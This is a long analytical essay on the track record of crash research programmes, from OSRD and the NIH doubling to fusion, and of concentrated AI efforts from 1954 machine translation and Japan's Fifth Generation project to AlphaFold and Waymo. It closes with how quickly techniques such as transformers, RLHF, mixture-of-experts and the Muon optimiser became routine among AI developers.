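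They found no clear evidence that scientific output had accelerated. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers didn't rise, although their share of the basic research budget did. They also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published.

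Freeman and Van Reenen blame part of the disappointment on the speed of the increase. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. Doubling the field in five years takes about 271 recruits a year, but keeping it at its new size takes only 100, so nearly two thirds of the openings disappear once the field reaches its target. Expansion also disrupts laboratories. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the cost rises steeply with the speed of expansion, as *GATE* does for computing power.

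Young researchers bore most of the adjustment. The number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs) rose rapidly during the doubling, while the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate fell from 35% to 24% for experienced applicants and from about 21% to 15% for first-time applicants. Scientists responded by writing more proposals, and by 2007 winners were submitting about two for each award, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, Freeman and Van Reenen's shorter account in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

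This is fairly good evidence that a sudden increase in funding achieves less than a gradual one. It is weaker evidence that the money achieved little, because nobody knows what would have happened without it and paper counts don't measure quality. Publication data that end in 2005 would also miss slow returns. For example, the NIH's Vaccine Research Center opened in 2000, in the middle of the doubling, and its scientists later helped design the spike protein in Moderna's vaccine.

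### What wartime research left behind

Slow returns are easier to see after a funding surge that ended long ago. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush headed, signed over 2,200 research contracts worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. They covered many fields, including radar, penicillin, rockets and early computing. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

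Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, followed the effects to 1970. They divided American invention into clusters, each one field of technology in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's wartime patents that came from OSRD work. Patenting in clusters with high and low shares had grown in parallel from 1930 until the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

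Most of the lasting gain came after a delay. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to pre-war levels. They rose sharply again in the 1950s and by 1965 were over ten times their pre-war number. The funded clusters had attracted firms and inventors who had no part in the war work.

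The parallel trends before the war are good evidence that OSRD hadn't just picked places where patenting was already growing faster. But comparing counties can't separate new invention from invention that moved between counties. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared the United States with Britain and France, and found that patenting in the most heavily funded technologies rose over 50% more in the United States. They are cautious about applying the result to modern research, which is larger and more global.

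These studies measured the amount and direction of invention, not the time saved. The boldest claim about time comes from MIT, which claimed in 1946 that five years of work on radar had advanced the field by 25 years. MIT was not a neutral judge of its own work, and there was no slower programme to compare it with.

### Cancer and fusion

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years. But in 1971 scientists didn't know which genes cause cancer or how, or that cancer is many diseases with different causes. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the effort a failure, given how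 many cancers doctors can now treat. But as a crash programme it missed its date by decades, because even with more money researchers didn't know which treatments to develop.

Fusion power is harder to judge. Researchers know the nuclear reaction well, but have struggled to keep the fuel hot and confined for long enough to produce useful energy. In 1976 American planners set out several budgets. They expected the larger ones to produce a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, and warned that the smallest might never produce one. Funding never reached the levels they asked for, and by the 1990s it had fallen below even the smallest budget, so nobody tested the plan. The planners' dates also depended on guesses about physics they didn't yet understand, so a fully funded programme might have spent more and still missed them.

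### Four conditions for success

Stine attributes much of the difference between Apollo and the energy programme to the goal and the customer. A Moon landing is a single event everyone can recognise, while the energy programme pursued diverse supplies, commercial viability and environmental protection, which sometimes conflicted. The government also bought the bombs and rockets itself, whereas new energy technologies needed private buyers. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, stress that a crash programme is much riskier when the underlying principles are unknown. The histories of the bomb, Apollo and the vaccines suggest that success also depends on being able to run many of the steps in parallel.

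The cancer and HIV programmes suggest that settled principles matter, but the COVID-19 vaccines don't fit this pattern well. In early 2020, no regulator had approved a messenger RNA vaccine, and nobody knew which type of vaccine would work. Warp Speed therefore backed three types. Money can make up for not knowing which of several plausible methods is best, as it did with uranium, provided that at least one works.

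A crash programme can fail even with a clear end point. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help produce 500,000 barrels of substitute oil a day by 1987. Engineers knew how to make oil from coal, and output was easy to measure. Congress closed the corporation in 1986, after oil prices had collapsed and the Reagan administration had withdrawn its support. OSRD, by contrast, succeeded with thousands of projects that shared no end point beyond winning the war.

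The US government bought Covid vaccines for everyone, which removed the commercial risk, but in 2021 people still had to decide whether to take them. A single customer can get a product made much faster, but does far less to speed up its use by millions of people.

Apollo only partly meets the condition about parallel steps. Contractors could build the hardware simultaneously, but crews had to test the spacecraft, the lander and the flight to the Moon in sequence before anyone attempted a landing. NASA met its deadline because it could combine some of the tests. The NIH could not save time in a similar way, because a scientist takes years to train however many others are training at the same time.

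A programme can also meet all four conditions and fail. From 1946 until Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, the American government spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Physicists understood fission, the goal was clear, the Air Force was the only customer, and two contractors developed rival engines in parallel. No aircraft flew on nuclear power, because a reactor with enough shielding to protect the crew was too heavy to be practical, and long-range missiles removed much of the need for such an aircraft.

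AI now fits some of the conditions better than it did when Martin and Halina made their comparison in 2019. They objected that no AI project had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but that is no longer true. Developers can also use scaling laws to lower a model's loss reliably, and these laws are closer to a settled principle than anything the field had then. Their objection that nobody agrees on how to recognise general intelligence still stands, so the conditions favour narrower goals with a clear test.

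These conditions are best treated as hypotheses, because people inferred them afterwards from a few famous cases. Famous successes are heavily over-represented. Wellerstein found that someone calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes from cancer to nutritional supplements, but hardly anyone calls for a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation. A fair reference class would include the nuclear aircraft, the government AI programmes of the 1980s and many efforts too obscure for anyone to cite. The success rate is three in eight if the bomb, Apollo and Warp Speed count as successes, and energy research, the NIH doubling, cancer, fusion and the nuclear aircraft count as failures. That figure is nearly worthless as a base rate, because nobody chose the eight at random, and including more of the forgotten programmes would probably lower it.

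## Whether earlier concentrated efforts in AI delivered

Governments have run large AI programmes since the 1950s, and most of them missed their main goals. One of the field's most important advances came from three people at a university. Some concentrated efforts have succeeded, though. A company team largely solved a fifty-year-old biology problem in about four years. Driverless cars now carry passengers in 14 cities, after a decade of missed target dates.

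### Machine translation

In New York on 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of only 250 words and six grammar rules, for operations such as swapping two words or choosing between two meanings. The demonstration still raised hopes of high-quality translation in the near future (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

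The 1954 Georgetown-IBM test of machine translation needed only six rules for its sixty or so sentences. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist in charge, estimated that scientific literature in general might need as many as a hundred. IBM's announcement, reprinted in CIO magazine, included a forecast of useful machine translation "five, perhaps three years hence".

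American defence and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they funded machine translation research for about a decade. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) lists $19.8 million in spending, roughly $200 million in today's prices. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, argues that the figure was nearer $12–13 million, mainly because much of the Air Force's money probably went on computer equipment.

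The researchers assumed that linguists could write enough dictionary entries and grammar rules by hand for computers to translate. ALPAC printed samples of the translations these systems were producing by the mid-1960s. In an article on space biology, the Air Force's system turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. Another program printed every possible meaning, so readers had to decide whether a word in a list of seeds meant "onion" or "bow". Rules about word order can't settle these choices, because the right meaning depends on what the article is about. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier".

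In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editors could fix the worst errors, but Georgetown's edited machine translations cost more than human ones and took slightly longer. The agencies didn't have a shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC concluded that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and recommended work on tools for human translators instead.

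Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor but thinks parts of ALPAC's assessment were unfair. ALPAC compared the hand-picked sentences of 1954 with the output of general systems, some still experimental, on unprepared text. It also considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian. By then two laboratories had installed Georgetown's system, so some readers must have preferred a bad translation to none.

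ALPAC's report ended most American government funding for about twenty years. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates the revival to the 1980s, when new rule-based approaches produced systems that people used in their work. IBM researchers then began using the Canadian parliament's bilingual records to estimate how words correspond, so the computer learned from examples. Google launched its free translation service in 2006 and switched it to neural networks in 2016. Even if the 2006 service counts as what IBM had in mind, the forecast was wrong by more than 45 years.

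### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), people expected a multibillion-dollar effort, comparable to the Moon landing, to build a machine that could think, talk and obey spoken commands.

Actual spending on the Fifth Generation project was much lower. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports a total of ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and about 100 young engineers. Another common figure, $320 million, differs mostly because of the exchange rate, as the two yen totals are only about 5% apart. IBM spent more than three times as much in 1982 alone.

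The ministry's research institute, ICOT, bet on logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps the computer should carry out. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by finding a proof. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If asked for Carol's grandparent, the computer searches for facts that satisfy the rule and returns Ann. Each use of a rule is a logical inference.

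A hard question can involve millions of inferences, many of which don't depend on one another. ICOT therefore designed parallel inference machines, which spread the work over hundreds of processors. It planned for 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, at a time when a typical workstation performed about 100,000.

The engineers succeeded in building fast machines. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum put their speed at 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system to run them, and trial programs for legal reasoning and biology. But Feigenbaum found that the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The Japanese computer companies that had lent staff to ICOT lost interest because customers had little use for the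 programs and the programming language was outside the mainstream.

Ordinary processors also got much faster while ICOT was working. Chip makers sold millions of them and used the revenue to develop a better design every couple of years. From the mid-1980s, processor speed grew by about 50% a year, enough to erase a tenfold lead in less than six years. A small institute that built a few special machines couldn't keep up. Tick (1992) notes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that critics could call ICOT naive for trying to leapfrog chips that improved every year.

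Programmers who gained speed by running logic programs in parallel also lost much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive. When an ordinary logic program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another rule. Keeping track of those alternatives across hundreds of processors is difficult, so programs in ICOT's language committed to one rule and discarded the rest.

Some specialists still judged the project favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could be a single framework for designing both machines and software. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, valued the training researchers received there and the contacts they made between companies and universities. Watkins, citing a 1992 New York Times article, reports that the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, presumably including people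 at the member companies. The training and contacts don't depend much on the project's technical approach, though. Tick concedes that the manufacturers could presumably have gained the same chip-design experience from a more conventional machine.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Other countries responded to Japan with their own programmes. Britain's Alvey programme spent about £350 million over five years and brought universities and companies closer together, but didn't revive the British computer industry. In the United States, rival companies pooled some of their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which produced few successful products before its members voted to dissolve it in 2000.

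The largest response was the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American armed forces, spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. DARPA modelled it on Apollo, with contractors developing chips, parallel computers and AI software at the same time. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman write that the goal was a machine that would run ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Three military applications were meant to combine the chips, computers and software.

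For the Army, contractors built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which steered with a video camera and a laser scanner. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace, and it later reached about 20 km/h. It had trouble with shadows and changes in light, and DARPA stopped work on it in the late 1980s. Carnegie Mellon University continued research on the same problem, and in 1995 its Navlab 5 car steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States while researchers worked the pedals.

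The Air Force's application, the Pilot's Associate, was meant to advise fighter pilots on threats, tactics and aircraft faults. It consisted of several expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Two teams of contractors got versions working in simulators, but the Air Force never put one into regular service.

The Navy wanted help managing battles. One product was FRESH, an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters that tracked which ships were ready for duty and suggested replacements when one dropped out. This was a much smaller job than managing a battle, and of the three applications it probably came closest to routine use.

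The programme's most valuable software may have been DART, which wasn't among the original applications. Military planners used it to schedule the movement of troops and supplies around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Defence officials later claimed that its savings had repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. They had an interest in making that claim, and had to guess what planners would have spent without DART, but even a fraction of the claimed savings would be a good return.

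By the late 1980s, DARPA clearly wouldn't get its thinking machine. Jack Schwartz, who took over the responsible office in 1987, cut the AI budget severely. He wanted DARPA to "surf", or back technologies that were about to take off, and he didn't think AI was one of them. He was right about expert systems, whose market was collapsing, and AI's next major period of rapid progress began 25 years later.

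### Three researchers and two graphics cards

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and get five guesses at each one. The Toronto entry was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team's. They had trained a neural network for five or six days on two graphics cards made for computer games, which cost about $500 each.

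This depended on large investments that others had made for other reasons, though no crash programme paid for it. Nvidia and its competitors had spent billions on graphics chips to meet demand for better games. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built ImageNet by paying tens of thousands of online workers to label photographs that the public had uploaded to the web for free. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s.

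The price of two graphics cards is therefore a poor measure of what the advance cost. A government that wanted the same result in 1990 would also have had to pay for the chips and the photographs, and to know that they were worth buying.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best example of a concentrated AI effort that worked. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind set up a team to predict it from the sequence of amino acids.

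Researchers had already agreed to test predictions of protein shapes through a contest called CASP, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have just worked out but not yet published, so they cannot look up the answers. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. The organisers regard about 90 as comparable with a laboratory result.

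On the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any known structure, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold won in 2018 with a score of 59, but its predictions were too inaccurate for many laboratory uses. The team then redesigned the system and scored 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 across all the proteins in the contest.

DeepMind had the money to keep specialists in biology, physics and machine learning on one problem for four years, which few university groups could afford. Training the system took only a few weeks on the equivalent of 100–200 graphics processors. The training data cost far more to produce. It came from a public archive where laboratories had been depositing protein structures since 1971. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures, which would have cost other researchers $17 billion to determine at a common rough estimate of $100,000 each.

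It is hard to say how many years DeepMind saved. In 2021 a university group came close to matching AlphaFold with far less computing power, but only after DeepMind had outlined its approach. Biologists took up the predictions quickly, helped by a free database that covered over 200 million proteins by 2022. Drug companies still have to test drugs on patients, however accurately they know a protein's shape.

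### Driverless cars

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best of the 15 finalists covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's vehicle won. In 2007, six vehicles completed a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic. The prizes totaled only a few million dollars, though the teams and their sponsors spent more.

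Google hired several of the leading researchers and started its own self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Car makers and start-ups followed, and their executives began to predict when self-driving cars would be available.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2012 | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 |
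| Ford: a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel | 2016 | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors: robotaxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

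Bloomberg reported a McKinsey estimate that the self-driving car industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022. General Motors alone put more than $10 billion into Cruise, which lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. Waymo's budget was also in the billions, so money doesn't explain why Waymo succeeded and Cruise failed.

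The need to prove that self-driving cars are safe was one cause of delay. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about one fatal accident for every 92 million miles, and at that rate the chance of driving 275 million miles without one is e^(−275/92), or about 5%. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance, and a thousand cars would take about 15 months. A well-funded company can shorten the wait by running more cars, but it first needs software that is safe enough for a thousand cars, and every major change to the software makes the earlier miles less informative.

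Waymo is now growing fast. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles its cars drive are without a passenger, so the rides may still cost a lot to provide. Its daily rides in California are also very few compared with Uber's more than 30 million trips a day worldwide.

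Public driverless rides began 15 years after a driverless car first completed a desert course. Forecasters in the 2010s were right that the technology would work, but most expected it far too soon, and several of the companies they spoke for gave up before it worked.

### Wrong method, too little compute, or goals too broad

Many AI researchers now blame the early failures on the method. Georgetown's linguists, ICOT's programmers and the builders of expert systems all expected people to write down the knowledge a machine needed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that systems built this way eventually lose to general methods that can use more computing power. Machine translation is good evidence for his argument, since it became fluent only after researchers stopped writing the rules.

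AlphaFold learned from data, but its designers also built in a lot of knowledge about geometry and how related proteins evolve. Waymo likewise relies on detailed maps as well as learning. Knowledge that people supply can help a system learn, even if it can't replace learning from data.

Another explanation is that the method was available but the computers were too slow. Researchers had the main algorithm for training neural networks by 1986. The Toronto network of 2012 took about 5 × 10^17 calculations to train. DARPA hoped to have a machine by 1993 that could run ten billion instructions a second, and a single training run on it would have taken about a year and a half. DARPA would also have needed over a million labelled photographs, at a time when few people owned a digital camera.

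But more computing power wouldn't have rescued the projects as their designers conceived them. A faster computer would have printed the same output, "cages of different fabrics", sooner. ICOT had one of the fastest machines in the world for its kind of problem and still couldn't find a use that customers wanted. The two explanations therefore work best together. Extra computing power helps when a method can turn it into better results, as the scaling laws describe for language models, and the early programmes mostly lacked such a method.

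The breadth of the goals explains less about which efforts delivered. It fits the Strategic Computing Initiative, where scheduling cargo and tracking ships worked better than building a machine that thinks. It fits machine translation and self-driving cars less well, since translating Russian science into English was a fairly narrow goal and driving a car from one address to another is a clear one. Language models have also succeeded at a much broader range of tasks than DARPA's planners had in mind. A narrow goal mainly makes it easier to find out early that a project is failing.

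AlphaFold also met most of the conditions that seemed to help crash programmes outside AI, which suggests that those conditions matter. IBM had more than enough money and computing power for a project like AlphaFold, but its attempt to bring AI to medicine met fewer of the conditions. From 2015, it spent about $4 billion buying health-data businesses for Watson Health, without an agreed test of success or consistent records to learn from. It sold most of the assets in 2022, reportedly for about $1 billion.

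These cases also differed in who chose the test. IBM and Georgetown picked the sentences for their own demonstration, and the desert races had no pedestrians. John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, warned in 1966 that small-scale experiments with language had proved "seriously deceptive". In the ImageNet and CASP contests, outsiders chose the material and kept the answers hidden, so a high score was much better evidence that a method would work on new cases. That evidence is still limited for tasks like driving, where the rarest situations cause the worst accidents and no test of ordinary size includes enough of them.

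## How long new techniques and tools take to become standard among AI developers

A few techniques have spread among AI developers within months, but others took most of a decade, and most proposed improvements never spread. Developers should be among the fastest groups to change their practice, because they have plenty of money, strong competitors, and few of the barriers that slow hospitals and factories.

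### Six techniques that became routine

The table gives dates for six well-known successes. Routine use means use by most frontier developers whose methods are known. In recent years, these developers have mostly been companies that publish their models' weights, many of them Chinese. The dates for routine use are judgements and could be off by half a year or more.

| Technique | First published | First large-scale use | Routine use | Main cause of the lag |
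|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | October 2018 (Google's BERT) | About 2020 | Missing scale |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | June 2017 | January 2022 (OpenAI's InstructGPT) | 2023 | Missing scale |
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | June 2020 (Google's GShard) | 2025 | Missing software |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | February 2023 (Meta's Llama) | Late 2023 | Missing software, soon supplied |
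| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | September 2024 | September 2024 (OpenAI's o1) | February 2025 | Time to copy a secret method |
| Muon | December 2024 | July 2025 (Moonshot's Kimi K2) | 2026 | No reason yet to switch |

A transformer processes all the words in a text at once, interpreting each by weighing the others, so developers can spread its training over many chips. The older LSTM processes words in order. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was about translation, and other developers had little reason to switch until 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT showed that a transformer trained on a lot of text could then learn many other tasks. By early 2021, the transformer was the de facto choice for processing sequences, according to *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues).

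In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs the second model scores highly. The 2017 paper used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, because no language model was yet good enough to be worth training this way. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, OpenAI found that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave competitors a commercial reason to copy its training method.

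A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters with little extra computation per token, but spreading tokens evenly across the experts is difficult. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) explains that a router left alone tends to favour a few experts, which then learn from more data and attract still more tokens. Google's early systems penalised uneven loads during training, and in late 2024 DeepSeek popularised a simpler correction that adjusts each expert's score after every step.

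Developers still haven't fully solved the problem of dividing work evenly among experts. Hernanz reports that in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in one layer received about 12 times an equal share of the work. In early runs of another model, Trinity Large, the experts collapsed. Its developers made six changes at once and never tested which ones helped. A company with a working ordinary model had good reason to avoid these problems until budgets grew large enough for the savings to matter.

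FlashAttention is a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer compares words. It works in blocks small enough for a chip's fast memory, so the chip doesn't need to write out the full table of comparisons, which has 64 million entries for 8,000 tokens. The result is the same apart from rounding, so developers risked almost nothing by adopting it. Meta used part of the method in Llama nine months after the paper, and PyTorch, the most popular software for training neural networks, added it in March 2023.

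To train a model to reason by reinforcement learning, a developer gives it problems with checkable answers and rewards it when its long written solution reaches the correct answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek published R1, along with its training method, a little over four months later. R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for o1. By the end of February 2025, Google, Anthropic and xAI had also released reasoning models.

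The new training spread so fast partly because it was a cheap addition to models that companies already had. The measured time also depends on the starting date. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) traces o1 back to chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its steps, which Google researchers published in January 2022. Counted from then, routine use took about three years. Earlier models were probably too weak for the new training, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

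The three techniques from 2017 took at least three years to become routine, and the three published since 2022 took less than two. The table exaggerates any acceleration, because a technique from 2023 that will need eight years can't be in it yet. Mamba, a rival to the transformer from December 2023, could be such a technique. Several companies combine it with transformer layers, but most don't use it. There may still be some real acceleration, since developers now share much of their software and can test a new method on strong existing models.

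### Most proposed improvements fail

Narang and colleagues, mostly at Google, produced the best early evidence on how often new techniques fail. To learn why developers had ignored so many published changes to the transformer, they rebuilt dozens of them in the same software and tested them under the same conditions.

The baseline model had 223 million parameters. The researchers trained it and each variant on about 34 billion tokens, then tested them on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They trained separate versions for translation. They kept the training settings fixed and, where possible, matched each variant to the baseline in parameters or computation. They repeated the early part of each run five times to measure how much results varied by chance.

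Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the plain transformer, several of them by very little. The variants that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function, or used more parameters or computation. Others that helped came from the same Google codebase as the test, which suggests that some improvements depend on details of the surrounding software.

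The fixed settings may have favored the baseline, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. This cut its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the plain transformer had reached 2.182 at the same point in training. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

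The test was a fairly good guide to what came next. Gated activations, a simpler form of normalisation called RMS norm, and mixture-of-experts all did well in it, and all are now routine in open models. (Some developers may have adopted them because of the test.)

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer proposals and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They list 20 modifications, but one is the unchanged baseline, so they tested 19. They measured accuracy on 12 benchmarks and used a strict significance threshold, because at the usual 5% level about one in 19 useless changes would be expected to look useful by luck.

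Only two changes passed. The better one raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other made training fail in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Five changes were clearly harmful. One of these raised the loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the loss could have adopted it.

Developers sometimes adopt a technique despite a bad result in such a test. Hyper-connections lowered accuracy by two points at the smaller size and failed to train at the larger one, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, describes a modified version as part of the design. QK-Norm, which Alibaba and Google use in open models, also missed the strict threshold. Developers value it for keeping large training runs stable, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure when the baseline is already stable.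 A re-test is therefore good evidence of whether a change works as published, but weaker evidence of whether someone will eventually make it work.

### Why Adam lasted a decade

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Adam, which dates from December 2014, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (m) and of the gradient's square (v). The gradient shows which way to move the parameter to reduce the loss. Adam then moves the parameter by about η × m/√v, where η is a step size the developer chooses. Dividing by √v means a parameter with small but consistent gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

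AdamW, a 2017 variant of the Adam optimiser, changed how parameters are shrunk during training and became the default for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as unchallenged for nearly a decade. Yet many proposed replacements supposedly trained models twice as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested those claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. For the smaller models, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped, then used those results to choose settings for the largest. They measured speedup by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, so an optimiser that needs 10 billion tokens where AdamW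 needs 14 billion has a speedup of 1.4×.

No rival optimiser trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had compared a carefully tuned new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a small model, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimisers.

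Developers were therefore right to be sceptical, and they also had a lot to lose. Suppose a training run costs $100 million. An optimiser with a 1.1× speedup saves about $9 million, but a 9% chance of ruining the run and having to start again with AdamW would cancel out the expected saving. With a true 2× speedup, the developer could accept a risk of up to 50%.

AdamW's age reduced that risk further. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, argues that a replacement has to beat AdamW on "total risk", not only on its loss curve. Engineers know how AdamW behaves, how to split its work across chips and how to run it with less precise numbers, and they have years of recipes to copy. These advantages would have kept developers using AdamW over a modestly better rival even if everyone had measured the rivals properly.

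### How Muon displaced it

Muon updates each matrix of parameters as a whole. It averages the gradients for the matrix, then adjusts the result so that the update is about equally strong in every direction, including those where the original gradient was weak. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, developed it with others for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

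Moonshot reported in February 2025 that the optimizer Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. That July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. In September, Wen and colleagues still treated K2 as a notable exception to developers' reliance on AdamW. A year later, according to Hernanz, most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models used Muon for most of their parameters.

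Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, goes further and writes that open frontier mixture-of-experts models with published recipes have switched to Muon since 2025, but Nemotron 3 Ultra still uses AdamW. The switch is also partial within each model. DeepSeek's engineers kept AdamW for a few components, including the ones that turn tokens into numbers and back. They also scaled Muon's updates so that they could reuse their AdamW settings, which made switching much easier.

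Muon also needed new software. AdamW treats each parameter separately, so engineers can divide a model among chips however they like, but Muon needs a whole matrix at once. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes how its developers had to divide this work among chips without duplicating it, limit a form of instability in the attention layers, and fit the optimiser's records into memory. Software quality can also determine which optimiser performs better. In small language-model tests, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that AdamW performed better when both had equal training time, because the reference version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own calculations. This is a much smaller problem in large runs, which process millions of tokens before each update.

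Muon's advantage may be smaller than its popularity suggests. Wen and colleagues predicted from their results that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though they didn't test mixture-of-experts models and that size is well beyond those they trained. DeepSeek's engineers cite faster progress and more stable training as reasons for using it. But companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training rarely publish a comparison at full size, since they would have to pay for the run twice.

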